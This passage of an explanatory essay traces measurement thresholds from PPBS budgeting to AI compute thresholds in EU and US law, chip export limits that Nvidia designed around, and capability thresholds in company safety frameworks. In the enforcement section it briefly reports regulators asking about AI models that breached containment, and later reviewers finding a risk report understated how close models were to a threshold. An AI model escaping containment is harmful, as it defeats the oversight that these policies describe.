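Rivlin proposed running experiments to get the missing evidence. The government would try several methods of teaching or health care in several places and measure the results before choosing one for the whole country. This would be slow and expensive, and some of the methods would fail. But HEW could not get the evidence by analysing its existing programs more carefully, because local officials had not set them up so that they could be compared. Stockfisch soon said much the same about the Pentagon's models of war.

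Rivlin also warned that if agencies rewarded results on a single measure, people would distort their work and cheat. Rewards that ignored the difficulty of the job would encourage schools to choose the brightest pupils and training programs to admit the workers who would find jobs most easily. She still wanted to measure performance, but recommended using several measures for each service and allowing for the difficulty of the problem. Campbell's gloomier paper on the corruption of social indicators appeared several years later.

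### The end of the requirement

On 21 June 1971 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which had replaced the Budget Bureau the year before, ended the civilian system with a short memorandum sent with its annual instructions for preparing budgets. The memorandum, which did not mention PPBS by name, told agencies that they no longer had to submit multi-year program and financing plans, program memoranda or special analytical studies with their requests. They could also stop preparing the tables that reconciled their program structures with the accounts in which Congress voted the money.

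In *A Death in the Bureaucracy* (1973), the budgeting scholar Allen Schick described the order that ended program budgeting and listed the reasons it had failed. The government had introduced the system everywhere at once, with little preparation. Its promoters had been arrogant towards the people who already ran the budget. Leaders had given it weak support and few resources, and there were not enough good analysts or data. Schick gave most weight to another cause, that the system never became part of the routine work of preparing and defending a budget. The analysts worked alongside the budget staff but on separate documents, and had little influence over the final budget.

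Havens, who had watched this from inside the Bureau, gave a similar account. The people promoting PPBS often excluded the existing budget staff and hinted broadly that they were not competent to analyse policy and should "stick to counting beans". But the budget staff knew how money moved through an agency, which commitments it had to meet and what a congressional committee would accept. Havens said that the analysis had "an aura of unreality" without them.

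The tables that OMB abolished matched agencies' plans, which grouped spending by purpose, to the old accounts under which Congress voted money. Before a program choice could enter the budget, someone at the agency had to translate it into salaries, equipment and grants. If the translation was late or rough, the budget staff still had to send Congress a budget, so they used the figures they had prepared in the usual way, and even a thoughtful plan could have no effect on spending.

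This explanation is better than the claim that the civilian agencies had nothing they could measure, since HEW had produced useful comparisons in a difficult field. It also explains why so many memoranda changed so little. A shortage of analysts does not explain that, because more analysts would have written more memoranda. Still, the causes are hard to separate, since an agency with poor data and an uninterested head would probably have ignored its analysts even if they had shared an office with the budget staff.

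### What outlived the paperwork

Havens distinguished the system's administrative process (the instructions, plans and memoranda) from its analytical concept, which was to decide how much to spend by comparing what the spending would achieve. Most of the criticism was about the process, and he thought most of it was valid. OMB cancelled the process, but he thought the concept survived. Budget staff had learned that it was useful to ask about costs, benefits and the effects of a decision in later years, and they began to do so routinely as part of the ordinary budget. He thought this worked better partly because people had stopped treating it as something special.

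Harlow was much more critical of PPBS, but he had also concluded that its productive parts did not need the overall framework. Wildavsky had recommended something similar in 1969.

Congress then adopted some of the same ideas. The Congressional Budget Act of 1974 required five-year projections of the effects of congressional decisions. It also gave Congress a single structure for deciding total spending and the means to get special studies of its choices. Havens thought a close reader of the act would find a great deal that looked "suspiciously like PPBS". Congress wanted to check the President's proposals, whereas most earlier improvements in budget information had helped him understand the executive branch and defend those proposals. The act created the Congressional Budget Office to provide the analysis, and Rivlin became its first director in 1975.

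Agencies also kept their analysis staff. The political scientist Edward Banfield, who disliked this development, noted that the Civil Service Commission had listed 563 senior officials associated with program analysis in 1970. Banfield (2023), in *Policy Science as Metaphysical Madness*, an older essay now available online, expected people trained in such analysis to dominate the upper levels of federal and state government within a decade or two. Radin, in *The Evolution of the Policy Analysis Field*, traces analysis units to the Pentagon of the early 1960s, where people assumed the units would sit at the top of an organisation and advise its leaders. The work later spread to lower levels of agencies and to organisations outside government. HEW's planning office also survived, and its successor still advises the Secretary of Health and Human Services.

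Havens had spent his career in the offices he was praising, and he gave no count of decisions that analysis had changed. The number of analysts doesn't show that analysis changed decisions either, since hiring analysts is only a step toward that. The 1974 act is firmer evidence, because Congress wrote several of the ideas into law three years after the executive branch had stopped requiring the documents.

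The failed mandate may also have been necessary. The budget staff who used the methods in the 1970s had learned them under PPBS, and the order had created many of the analysts' jobs. A slower start in three or four willing agencies might have produced better studies with less resentment, but the effort might also have ended when those agencies' heads left. Nobody tried it, so the history can't show which approach would have worked better.

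### The Pentagon kept the system

OMB's 1971 order ended the civilian requirement, but the Pentagon continued to budget this way. It later added a stage for carrying out the budget and changed the name to Planning, Programming, Budgeting, and Execution, or PPBE. In 2021 Congress created the independent Commission on PPBE Reform to examine the process, particularly whether it was slowing the adoption of new technology. After the commission had worked for two years and held more than 400 interviews, its *Final Report* (2024) recommended replacing the process.

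The commissioners thought the system had served the country well for many years. It gave leaders a structured process they could repeat every year, brought analysis into budget decisions and made them consider costs beyond the next year. It also gave many groups a hearing, which helped the department defend its proposals in Congress. The commission wanted to keep these advantages, and based its vision for a new process on the principles Enthoven and Smith had set out for the original.

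Its most consistent complaint was that the process was too slow. The department's strategic guidance was often late, and because many offices had to agree on it, it sometimes gave the services no clear direction. The services usually drew up their programs before the guidance was final. Analysts then had little time to study major disagreements, which reached senior leaders late, when fewer options remained. The central analytic offices, including the successor to Enthoven's, lacked the staff, tools and time to support so many decisions.

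The commission found that sixty years after Hitch regrouped the forces by mission for planning inside the Pentagon, the budget that went to Congress still began with categories such as research, procurement and operations. Finding the full cost of a program meant collecting figures from different parts of the budget. The commission proposed organising the budget by service, then by type of capability, such as tactical aviation, and only then by program and stage. Although the Pentagon had kept the planning system, it had not fully closed the gap between planning and budgeting that Schick and Havens had seen in the civilian agencies.

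Spending rules caused some of the problems. Most operating money expires at the end of the fiscal year, so an office with money left in September has an incentive to spend it on something unimportant. The commission found that this could lead to a "year-end spending spree" and suggested letting the department carry 5 percent of the money into a second year. Congress often fails to pass a budget on time and extends the previous year's funding through a continuing resolution, which generally prohibits new programs. The commission wanted to allow some new programs to start under these resolutions.

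Its recommendations first led to more plans. The defence act for fiscal year 2025 directed the Department of Defense to set up a cross-department team to oversee them. In January 2025 the department's *DOD PPBE Reform Implementation Plan* described 26 initiatives meant to reach their goals by 2028. That July, its *Activities and Proposals in Support of Planning, Programming, Budgeting, and Execution Reform* (2025) listed activities and proposals to accompany the 2026 budget.

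The commission's proposed replacement, the Defense Resourcing System, had not taken over by mid-2026. The Department of War, as the Pentagon was now called, still described the work as modernising PPBE on its official web page, *Planning, Programming, Budgeting, and Execution (PPBE) Reform*, where a timeline of the system's evolution was "coming soon". This doesn't show that the reforms have failed, since many of the smaller changes do not depend on a new name. But in October 2026, Mackenzie Eaglen of the American Enterprise Institute warned in the report *Durable Defense* that the government's wider program of Pentagon reforms would not last without sustained support and structural changes.

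Congress has not fixed its part of the problem. The military spent all of fiscal year 2025 under a continuing resolution for the first time, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. Better analysis inside the Pentagon could not have prevented this.

The department is also still struggling with its accounts. The commission had found that some of the department's computer systems were antiquated and made it hard to get reliable data quickly. In November 2026 the Pentagon failed its ninth annual audit in a row, although an official said that a majority of its units had passed for the first time (Stone, 2026, *Pentagon fails ninth straight audit despite progress in organizing finances*). An audit tests whether the accounts are reliable, not whether the spending was sensible. But an analyst who wants to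 compare two forces has to know what each one costs, and Enthoven and Smith complained in 1971 that the Pentagon often did not know.

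## Computing power as a legal threshold for AI

When lawmakers began writing rules for the most powerful AI models in 2023, they could not measure what worried them, a problem many civilian agencies had also faced under PPBS. Nobody could say in advance how likely a model was to help someone build a weapon or to act against its developer's instructions. But companies have to know whether a law applies to them. Lawmakers in Brussels, Washington and Sacramento all chose training compute as the measure, although they set different thresholds.

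### Why lawmakers chose compute

Developers know early how much computing power they will use to train a large model, because they have to reserve thousands of chips in advance for weeks or months of use. The European Commission's guidelines, quoted in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, describe "considerable planning which includes the upfront allocation of compute resources", so a developer can usually foresee crossing a legal threshold. Developers can't test a model's capabilities until the model exists.

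Compute is also hard to fake, at least in principle. A developer can raise a test score by training on similar questions, but carrying out 10<sup>25</sup> operations requires many chips and a lot of electricity. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which argues for a way to pause AI development, favours compute for its objectivity but concedes that it is an indirect proxy for risk.

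Capability has also risen with compute. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the compute used to train frontier systems doubled about every six months and grew 350-million-fold over 13 years. A model trained with a million times more compute than another is very likely to be more capable. But this trend is much weaker evidence about two models just above and just below the threshold, whose compute may differ by a few percent.

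Finally, a high threshold affects few companies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that the burden on the industry is low because only a handful of firms can do frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which informed the state's law, describes useful thresholds as compromises between what deserves scrutiny and what regulators can measure.

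These reasons don't establish where the threshold should be. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares proposals for international agreements on AI, four of which name a level of training compute that governments should prohibit. The levels range from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> operations, a thousandfold difference. McNamara's analysts had a curve of damage against warheads when they chose their percentages, but there is no comparable curve of danger against compute. The proposed limits are all round powers of ten, which suggests that nobody calculated them from one.

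### Calculating a model's compute

For most language models, training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are the words and pieces of words it learns from. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

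6 × (4 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations

That is 3.6 times the EU's threshold for the most advanced models and a little over a third of the 10<sup>26</sup> that American lawmakers chose. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, took about this much compute to train. If frontier compute doubles every six months, developers will go from that level to 10<sup>26</sup> in about nine months, and the gap between the European and American thresholds is only 20 months of growth.

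### The laws in December 2026

| Rule | Compute line | Other conditions | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10<sup>23</sup>, as a guide | Model generates language, images or video | Duties since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | 10<sup>25</sup> | Developer can contest; Commission can add models | Fines possible since August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | 10<sup>26</sup> | More duties for developers with high revenue | In force since January 2026 |
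| New York, RAISE Act | 10<sup>26</sup> | More duties for developers with high revenue | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10<sup>26</sup> | Reporting to the federal government | Issued October 2023, revoked January 2025 |
| California, SB 1047 | 10<sup>26</sup> | Training cost above $100 million | Vetoed September 2024 |

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the EU's AI Act presumes that a model above the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold matches or exceeds the most advanced models and therefore poses a "systemic risk", for example to public health or security. Developers of models in this category must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. In the same notice, it can argue that its model is less capable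 than the compute suggests, and if the Commission agrees, the extra duties no longer apply. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk.

The 10<sup>23</sup> threshold helps decide whether a model counts as general-purpose. The Commission's working paper had suggested 10<sup>22</sup>, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), and the final guidelines raised it tenfold. The guidelines are the Commission's reading of the Act, which only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret authoritatively.

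Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by evaluating models, restricting their access to the market and imposing fines of up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A package of amendments called the Omnibus postponed other parts of the Act, but according to the National Law Review it left the rules for general-purpose models on schedule. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

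Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025. The law's computing threshold counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). A developer that exceeds the threshold and has more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish how it governs its models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

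New York's RAISE Act at first combined the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold with a training cost above $100 million. An amendment then adopted California's definition of covered models (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*) and replaced the compute-based test for "large" developers with one based on revenue (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). New York and California may have to defend their laws, because a December 2025 executive order told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025).

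The two American measures that failed went further in some respects. President Joe Biden's 2023 order also covered hardware, with reporting rules for computing clusters above 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. President Trump revoked it on returning to office. SB 1047 would have required a state body to reset the compute threshold from 2027, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill. Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and that smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. A year later he signed a bill with the same compute threshold but lighter duties, mostly concerning transparency.

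### Modified and distilled models

Developers often build new models out of old ones, so each law needs a rule about whose compute counts. Suppose a second company adapts the model in the example. Under the Commission's guidelines, it takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, a third of the original compute. A company that used 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> would not take on those duties, even though a new model trained with the same amount would exceed the systemic-risk threshold. California adds the second company's compute to the original, for a total of 4.7 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which is less than half of the state's threshold.

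*Distillation* is a bigger problem for compute thresholds, because a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one and get much of the large one's ability for a fraction of the compute. The EU's guidelines count the original model's compute as well as the compute used for the distillation, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). That works when a company distils its own model, but a rival that buys access to the model and trains on its answers may not know how much compute went into the original.

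The original text of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act covered models distilled from frontier models once the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. New York replaced this with California's definition, which mentions fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but not distillation.

### Too many models over the line, and too few

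Critics of the EU's threshold usually say it is becoming too low. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably exceed it in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update. The Commission must adjust the threshold when technology requires it, and can do so by delegated act, without a new law. As of April it had not committed to a change, and the threshold was still 10<sup>25</sup> in September.

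But the threshold may also be getting too high, because better training methods let developers reach a given level of ability with less compute. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a model with 671 billion parameters that uses only 37 billion of them on each token. The formula depends on the parameters in use, so training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a third of the EU's threshold. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 came close to the leading American models of the time.

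These complaints call for opposite corrections. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10<sup>26</sup>, it could concentrate on fewer developers but would miss more models that are capable for their compute. Lowering the threshold enough to cover V3 would bring in many more models that nobody is worried about. An expert panel that regularly revises the threshold, as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests, could keep it up to date, but the trade-off would remain because models with equal compute differ in what they can do.

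The laws also don't count the compute a model uses after training. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a 500-token reply from the 400-billion-parameter model takes 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations. If its developer has it generate 50,000 tokens of reasoning first, it uses a hundred times more and may solve a problem that it would otherwise have got wrong. Its training compute, and so its legal position, is the same in both cases. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing regimes and finds that all of them use training compute as the trigger and none imposes a duty based on the compute used to run a model.

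### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept these points but reply that a threshold only has to identify the models worth a closer look. *Beyond Training* itself concludes that thresholds remain useful for a first screening of models that may be highly capable, even though they do not govern what happens after training.

A computing threshold is easier to defend when crossing it leads to a closer look. Military planners in Vietnam often bombed on the basis of a letter grade, whereas a developer that crosses the EU's threshold has to run tests and file reports, and can argue that its model does not belong in the category. If the model is wrongly included, the developer loses some money and staff time. If a model below the threshold is wrongly left out, the Commission can designate it.

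The reply is weaker for California. SB 53 includes the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold in its definition of a frontier model, so the law does not cover a dangerous model trained with less computing power. The California Legislature acknowledged this in *California SB 53* (2025), which finds that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need more legislation. The law provides for a yearly review of its definitions, but a distilled model may take less time to produce than a review takes to complete.

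Even in Europe, how well the filter works depends on the staff who review the notices. Just before enforcement began, Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the evaluation unit at 36 people. If developers send tens of notices a year, each with an argument that the model is harmless, the unit could end up like the Budget Bureau's examiners, with more memoranda than it can use.

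A compute threshold also relies on figures that developers supply. The Commission's guidelines correctly call compute "straightforward for providers to estimate", as quoted in PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, but nobody independently checks the estimate. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that none of the jurisdictions it examined had a technical way to verify a developer's figure or confirm that the developer had disclosed all its training runs. In November 2026, several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell asked EU leaders to build that capacity, in a letter summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

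Compute is hard to fake only in the sense that a developer cannot do without it. A developer could still leave an experiment out of the reported total, as an officer in Vietnam could add bodies to a count. An inspector would have better evidence than the US command in Vietnam (MACV) did, provided someone requested the records of chip purchases and electricity use.

The Commission's early enforcement work fits the idea of a filter reasonably well. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about every instance in which their models had breached containment, including whether it had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. Incidents prompted these questions, which could not have been derived from a compute figure.

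### Chips designed to fit under a limit

A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run has little reason to shrink it just to avoid some testing and paperwork. American limits on chip exports give a better idea of how firms respond when a threshold matters to them. Exceeding those limits with a chip could cost Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, its sales of that chip in China.

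In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports of advanced chips to China. The rule covered an AI chip only if it had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The processing score is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.

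Nvidia's A100 chip reached both thresholds. Within weeks the company was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing power but a slower link. In 2023 it also slowed the link on its next and much faster chip, the H100, to make the H800. These comparisons follow from Nvidia's published specifications.

| Chip | Processing score | Link speed (GB per second) | October 2022 limits | October 2023 limits |
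|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | about 5,000 | 600 | Restricted | Restricted |
| A800 | about 5,000 | 400 | Allowed | Restricted |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Restricted | Restricted |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | Allowed | Restricted |
| H20 | about 2,370 | 900 | Allowed | Allowed |

Nvidia had broken no rule. The slower link hampered large training runs, in which chips constantly exchange data, but good engineers could work around much of the problem. DeepSeek trained V3, which fell below Europe's compute threshold, on about 2,000 H800s, chips that Nvidia had designed to fall below an American threshold.

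A year later, BIS dropped link speed from the measure, so that a high processing score alone was enough to restrict a chip. It added a measure of performance per unit of chip area, which made it harder to get around the limit by selling several small chips in place of a large one. The new rule also required exporters to notify BIS about some chips just below the restricted level, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. This was a sensible addition, because it let officials see what companies were selling near the limit before deciding whether to change it.

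Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored about 2,370, just under the 2,400 at which one of the rule's lower tiers began. The H20 was much slower than the H800 at calculation, but it could move data in and out of memory very quickly, which made it good at running trained models. The score was based on calculation, so it did not reflect this strength, just as compute thresholds for models do not count the compute used to run them.

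Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned in December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip around a particular line, she would control the new chip the next day. The government took until April 2025 to tell Nvidia that the company needed a licence to sell its redesigned chip, the H20, to China, and that summer it said it would grant the licences.

Nvidia's behaviour is close to what Goodhart's law predicts, but it can also be seen as ordinary compliance. Any limit on chips defines what manufacturers may sell, and a government that wants some trade to continue should expect them to sell right up to it. The 2022 limits failed because a chip just below them was nearly as useful for training as one above them. Designing a product to fit a rule does little damage if the rule measures what matters. The October 2023 measure was better in this respect, at least for training, and Nvidia had to cut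 computing power much further to make the H20 comply with it.

### From buying chips to renting them

In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review of licences for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips. The H200's processing score is about the same as the H100's and more than three times the 2022 limit. The Federal Register text also introduced a cap on shipments of a product to China and Macau, set at half the amount sold for use in the United States. ByteDance and Tencent later received the first deliveries, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*, although most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacked the power to run them.

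Chinese companies could also get computing power by renting it abroad. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) describes an arrangement between ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary and Nscale, a British company with a data centre in Norway. The subsidiary provided 73 percent of Nscale's revenue in 2025. The B200 is more than twice as fast as the H200. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that BIS had required licences since November 2023 for exports of advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. But in a rental, the chips can stay with a non-Chinese owner.

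By early November 2026, Nvidia was asking its overseas cloud partners to keep at least 51 percent of their business non-Chinese, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026). A quota like this limits the Chinese share of a provider's business but not the amount, so a provider could double its rentals to Chinese customers if it also doubled the rest of its business.

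Under a rule that BIS put into force on 19 November, exporters need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with Chinese headquarters or parents. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a total processing score of 12,000,000. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using remote computing in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

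A B200 scores about 36,000, so the threshold is equivalent to roughly 330 of them, and ByteDance's 2,000 in Norway would come to about six times that. A cluster at the limit can perform 7.5 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second at 16 bits. If it achieves 40 percent of that in practice, it needs a little over a year to reach the EU's threshold for models, 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and almost four years to train the model in the earlier example, so a developer could not keep up with the frontier on one such cluster.

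A company might try to stay below the threshold by using several data centres. BIS anticipated this and adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole. The rule also applies when a data centre changes customers after the chips have arrived, and centres already above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. Companies now have a reason to argue about what counts as linked, and Morrison Foerster was already advising operators with several sites to check whether BIS might treat those sites as one. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, so the definition may change before anyone has tested it.

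The same rule removed most of a January 2025 regulation that had never taken full effect. One removed provision would have controlled exports of the weights (the trained parameters) of closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. US export rules therefore no longer have a compute threshold for models, but they have a stricter one for the machines that train them.

Some buyers ignored the limits. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, December 2026) estimated that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts had ended up in China. If each chip and its supporting equipment draws about 1.5 kilowatts, that is around a million chips. Stopping such shipments takes people who can trace where the chips went. A better formula would not have stopped them, because smugglers do not need a chip that scores below the limit.

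## Capability thresholds in AI companies' safety frameworks

A compute threshold can identify models that deserve a closer look, but it gives their developers little help in deciding what to do next. The leading companies rely mostly on their own safety frameworks for those decisions. In these frameworks, they promise stronger safeguards once a model reaches a capability threshold.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published one of the first of these policies in 2023. The current version is the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Its lower biological threshold covers models that could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. Testers can question a model about laboratory work, or compare the plans that volunteers draw up with and without its help. The safeguards include filters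 that block dangerous answers and security measures to prevent theft of the model.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework both include thresholds for cyberattacks, which Anthropic's list leaves out. All three companies have thresholds for AI that automates AI research, but at very different levels.

| Company | Version | A threshold for AI research |
|---|---|---|
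| Anthropic | July 2026 | Models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at a competitive cost |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | The model is like giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with 2024 |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | The model can automate the work of "any team of researchers at Google focused on improving AI" at about the same cost |

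OpenAI's High threshold is much lower than the others, because a company could give every researcher a good assistant long before it could do without researchers. OpenAI has a separate Critical level for full automation. According to FutureSearch, a forecasting company, the report Google DeepMind published with Gemini 4 Argon lists both of its research thresholds as not reached. Because the definitions differ so much, one model could reach its developer's threshold while an equally capable model from another company does not.

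Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, a model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused parts of the development of its Astra model in August 2026 after the model crossed the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

The law now requires some of these policies but lets the companies choose the thresholds. Under California's SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework, describe the thresholds it uses to identify catastrophic risks, and follow what it has published. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. A company that breaks its own published rule can therefore face a penalty, but it can also change the rule first. Anthropic deals with SB 53 in a separate document, so a promise in its Responsible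 Scaling Policy may not be a legal duty. New York's law will require much the same as SB 53 from January. In the EU, developers can meet their duties under the AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice, under which they write a framework with measurable levels of risk and share it with the Commission.

### The threshold Anthropic could not rule out

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of safeguards than it had ever applied. Anthropic had ruled out that any earlier model had reached the biological threshold. It said it could no longer do so for Claude Opus 4, though it had not established that the model had reached the threshold.

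Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force called for this. It allowed the company to release a model with ordinary safeguards only if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the threshold, so any serious doubt about a model counted in favour of more protection. Anthropic had adopted this approach in October 2024 in place of fixed tests, which it thought might miss new risks or be too cautious.

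One trial shows why a score could not settle the matter. Anthropic had small groups of people draw up plans for acquiring a biological weapon, some using only the internet and others also using Claude Opus 4. According to the system card, the report published with the model, the internet group scored 25 percent on average and the Opus 4 group scored 63 percent, a ratio of about 2.5. Anthropic had estimated that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 would add significant risk. The measured ratio was below both figures, but each average had a margin of error of 13 points. If the true averages were 20 and 70 percent, the ratio would be 3.5. An automatic trigger at 2.8, applied to the measured ratio, would have left the ordinary safeguards in place.

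Anthropic's precaution was a sensible response to an uncertain measurement, and its drawbacks were small compared with the possible harm. The filters blocked some legitimate questions about biology and cost money to run, but Anthropic could still sell the model. OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025, when it applied its High safeguards for biology to ChatGPT agent without definite evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

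Eight days before the Opus 4 release, Anthropic made the security part of ASL-3 easier to meet. Previously, the only insiders it did not have to guard against were highly sophisticated ones working for a foreign state. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and anyone a state had compromised. Anthropic argued that the biological danger came mainly from large numbers of people getting past the filters, and that the few employees capable of stealing a model did not add much to it. The argument is reasonable for this particular danger, but Anthropic narrowed its commitment in the same month that it first had to meet it.

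### A higher threshold for new weapons

By 2026 Anthropic was judging its models against two biological thresholds, a lower one for weapons that already exist and a higher one for new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one.

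A model reaches the higher threshold if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few hundred specialists in the world who can take such a weapon from design to use. Nobody can test this fully without making the weapon. Developers have to break the work into safer parts, test the model on those, and judge how well the results would carry over to the whole task.

The wording has also changed. In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold above the first one, covering models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state program. In May 2026, it revised the threshold for new weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". The revised condition, that a model could stand in for a scarce expert, is more precise than substantial help and may be harder to meet. But it concerns a private team, which is weaker than a state's weapons program, so the new threshold is not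 simply higher than the old one.

Crossing the higher threshold would bring limited changes. Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses and to advise governments on detecting the most worrying threats. It recommends that the industry as a whole adopt protections that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to defeat, including a demanding level of security from a scale devised at RAND, but it does not promise to do so unilaterally.

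### Measuring the speed of AI research

The threshold for AI research is harder to test than the biological ones because it depends partly on how fast the whole field progresses. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all its researchers and engineers, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase. The company can act on an observed or expected doubling.

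Doubling means making as much progress in one year as the earlier pace would have produced in two. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times the computing power and makes training three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. At double speed, a year brings two ninefold gains, which multiply to an 81-fold gain.

Anthropic first relied on tests of whether a model could do research tasks. By the time it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, models were scoring near the maximum on most of its tests of autonomy, according to the *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Scores that high don't show how far a model's abilities extend beyond the test. Anthropic wrote that month that it did not think Opus 4.6 had crossed the research threshold then in force, but that ruling this out required "assessments that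 are more subjective than we would like".

One source of those assessments was a survey of Anthropic's own staff, which METR (2026) found provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that people give unreliable answers to this kind of question. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. It still agreed with the conclusion because its own tests supported it and nobody had publicly reported the model automating research in any important field.

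METR's tests then began to prove inadequate as well. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on what the model could do. METR thought the model was still unlikely to be able to automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on past trends and information from Anthropic because the test results alone were not enough.

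Anthropic's risk report in August depended even more on judgement. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said Claude was writing a large majority of the code merged into its production systems, but AI had not yet made its research twice as fast. METR saw a private version of the report that was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a central estimate of the speedup just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low. Yet the company added that the overall speedup might plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

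METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The August report had therefore understated how close the company was to the threshold, even if it was right about the danger.

### About twice as fast

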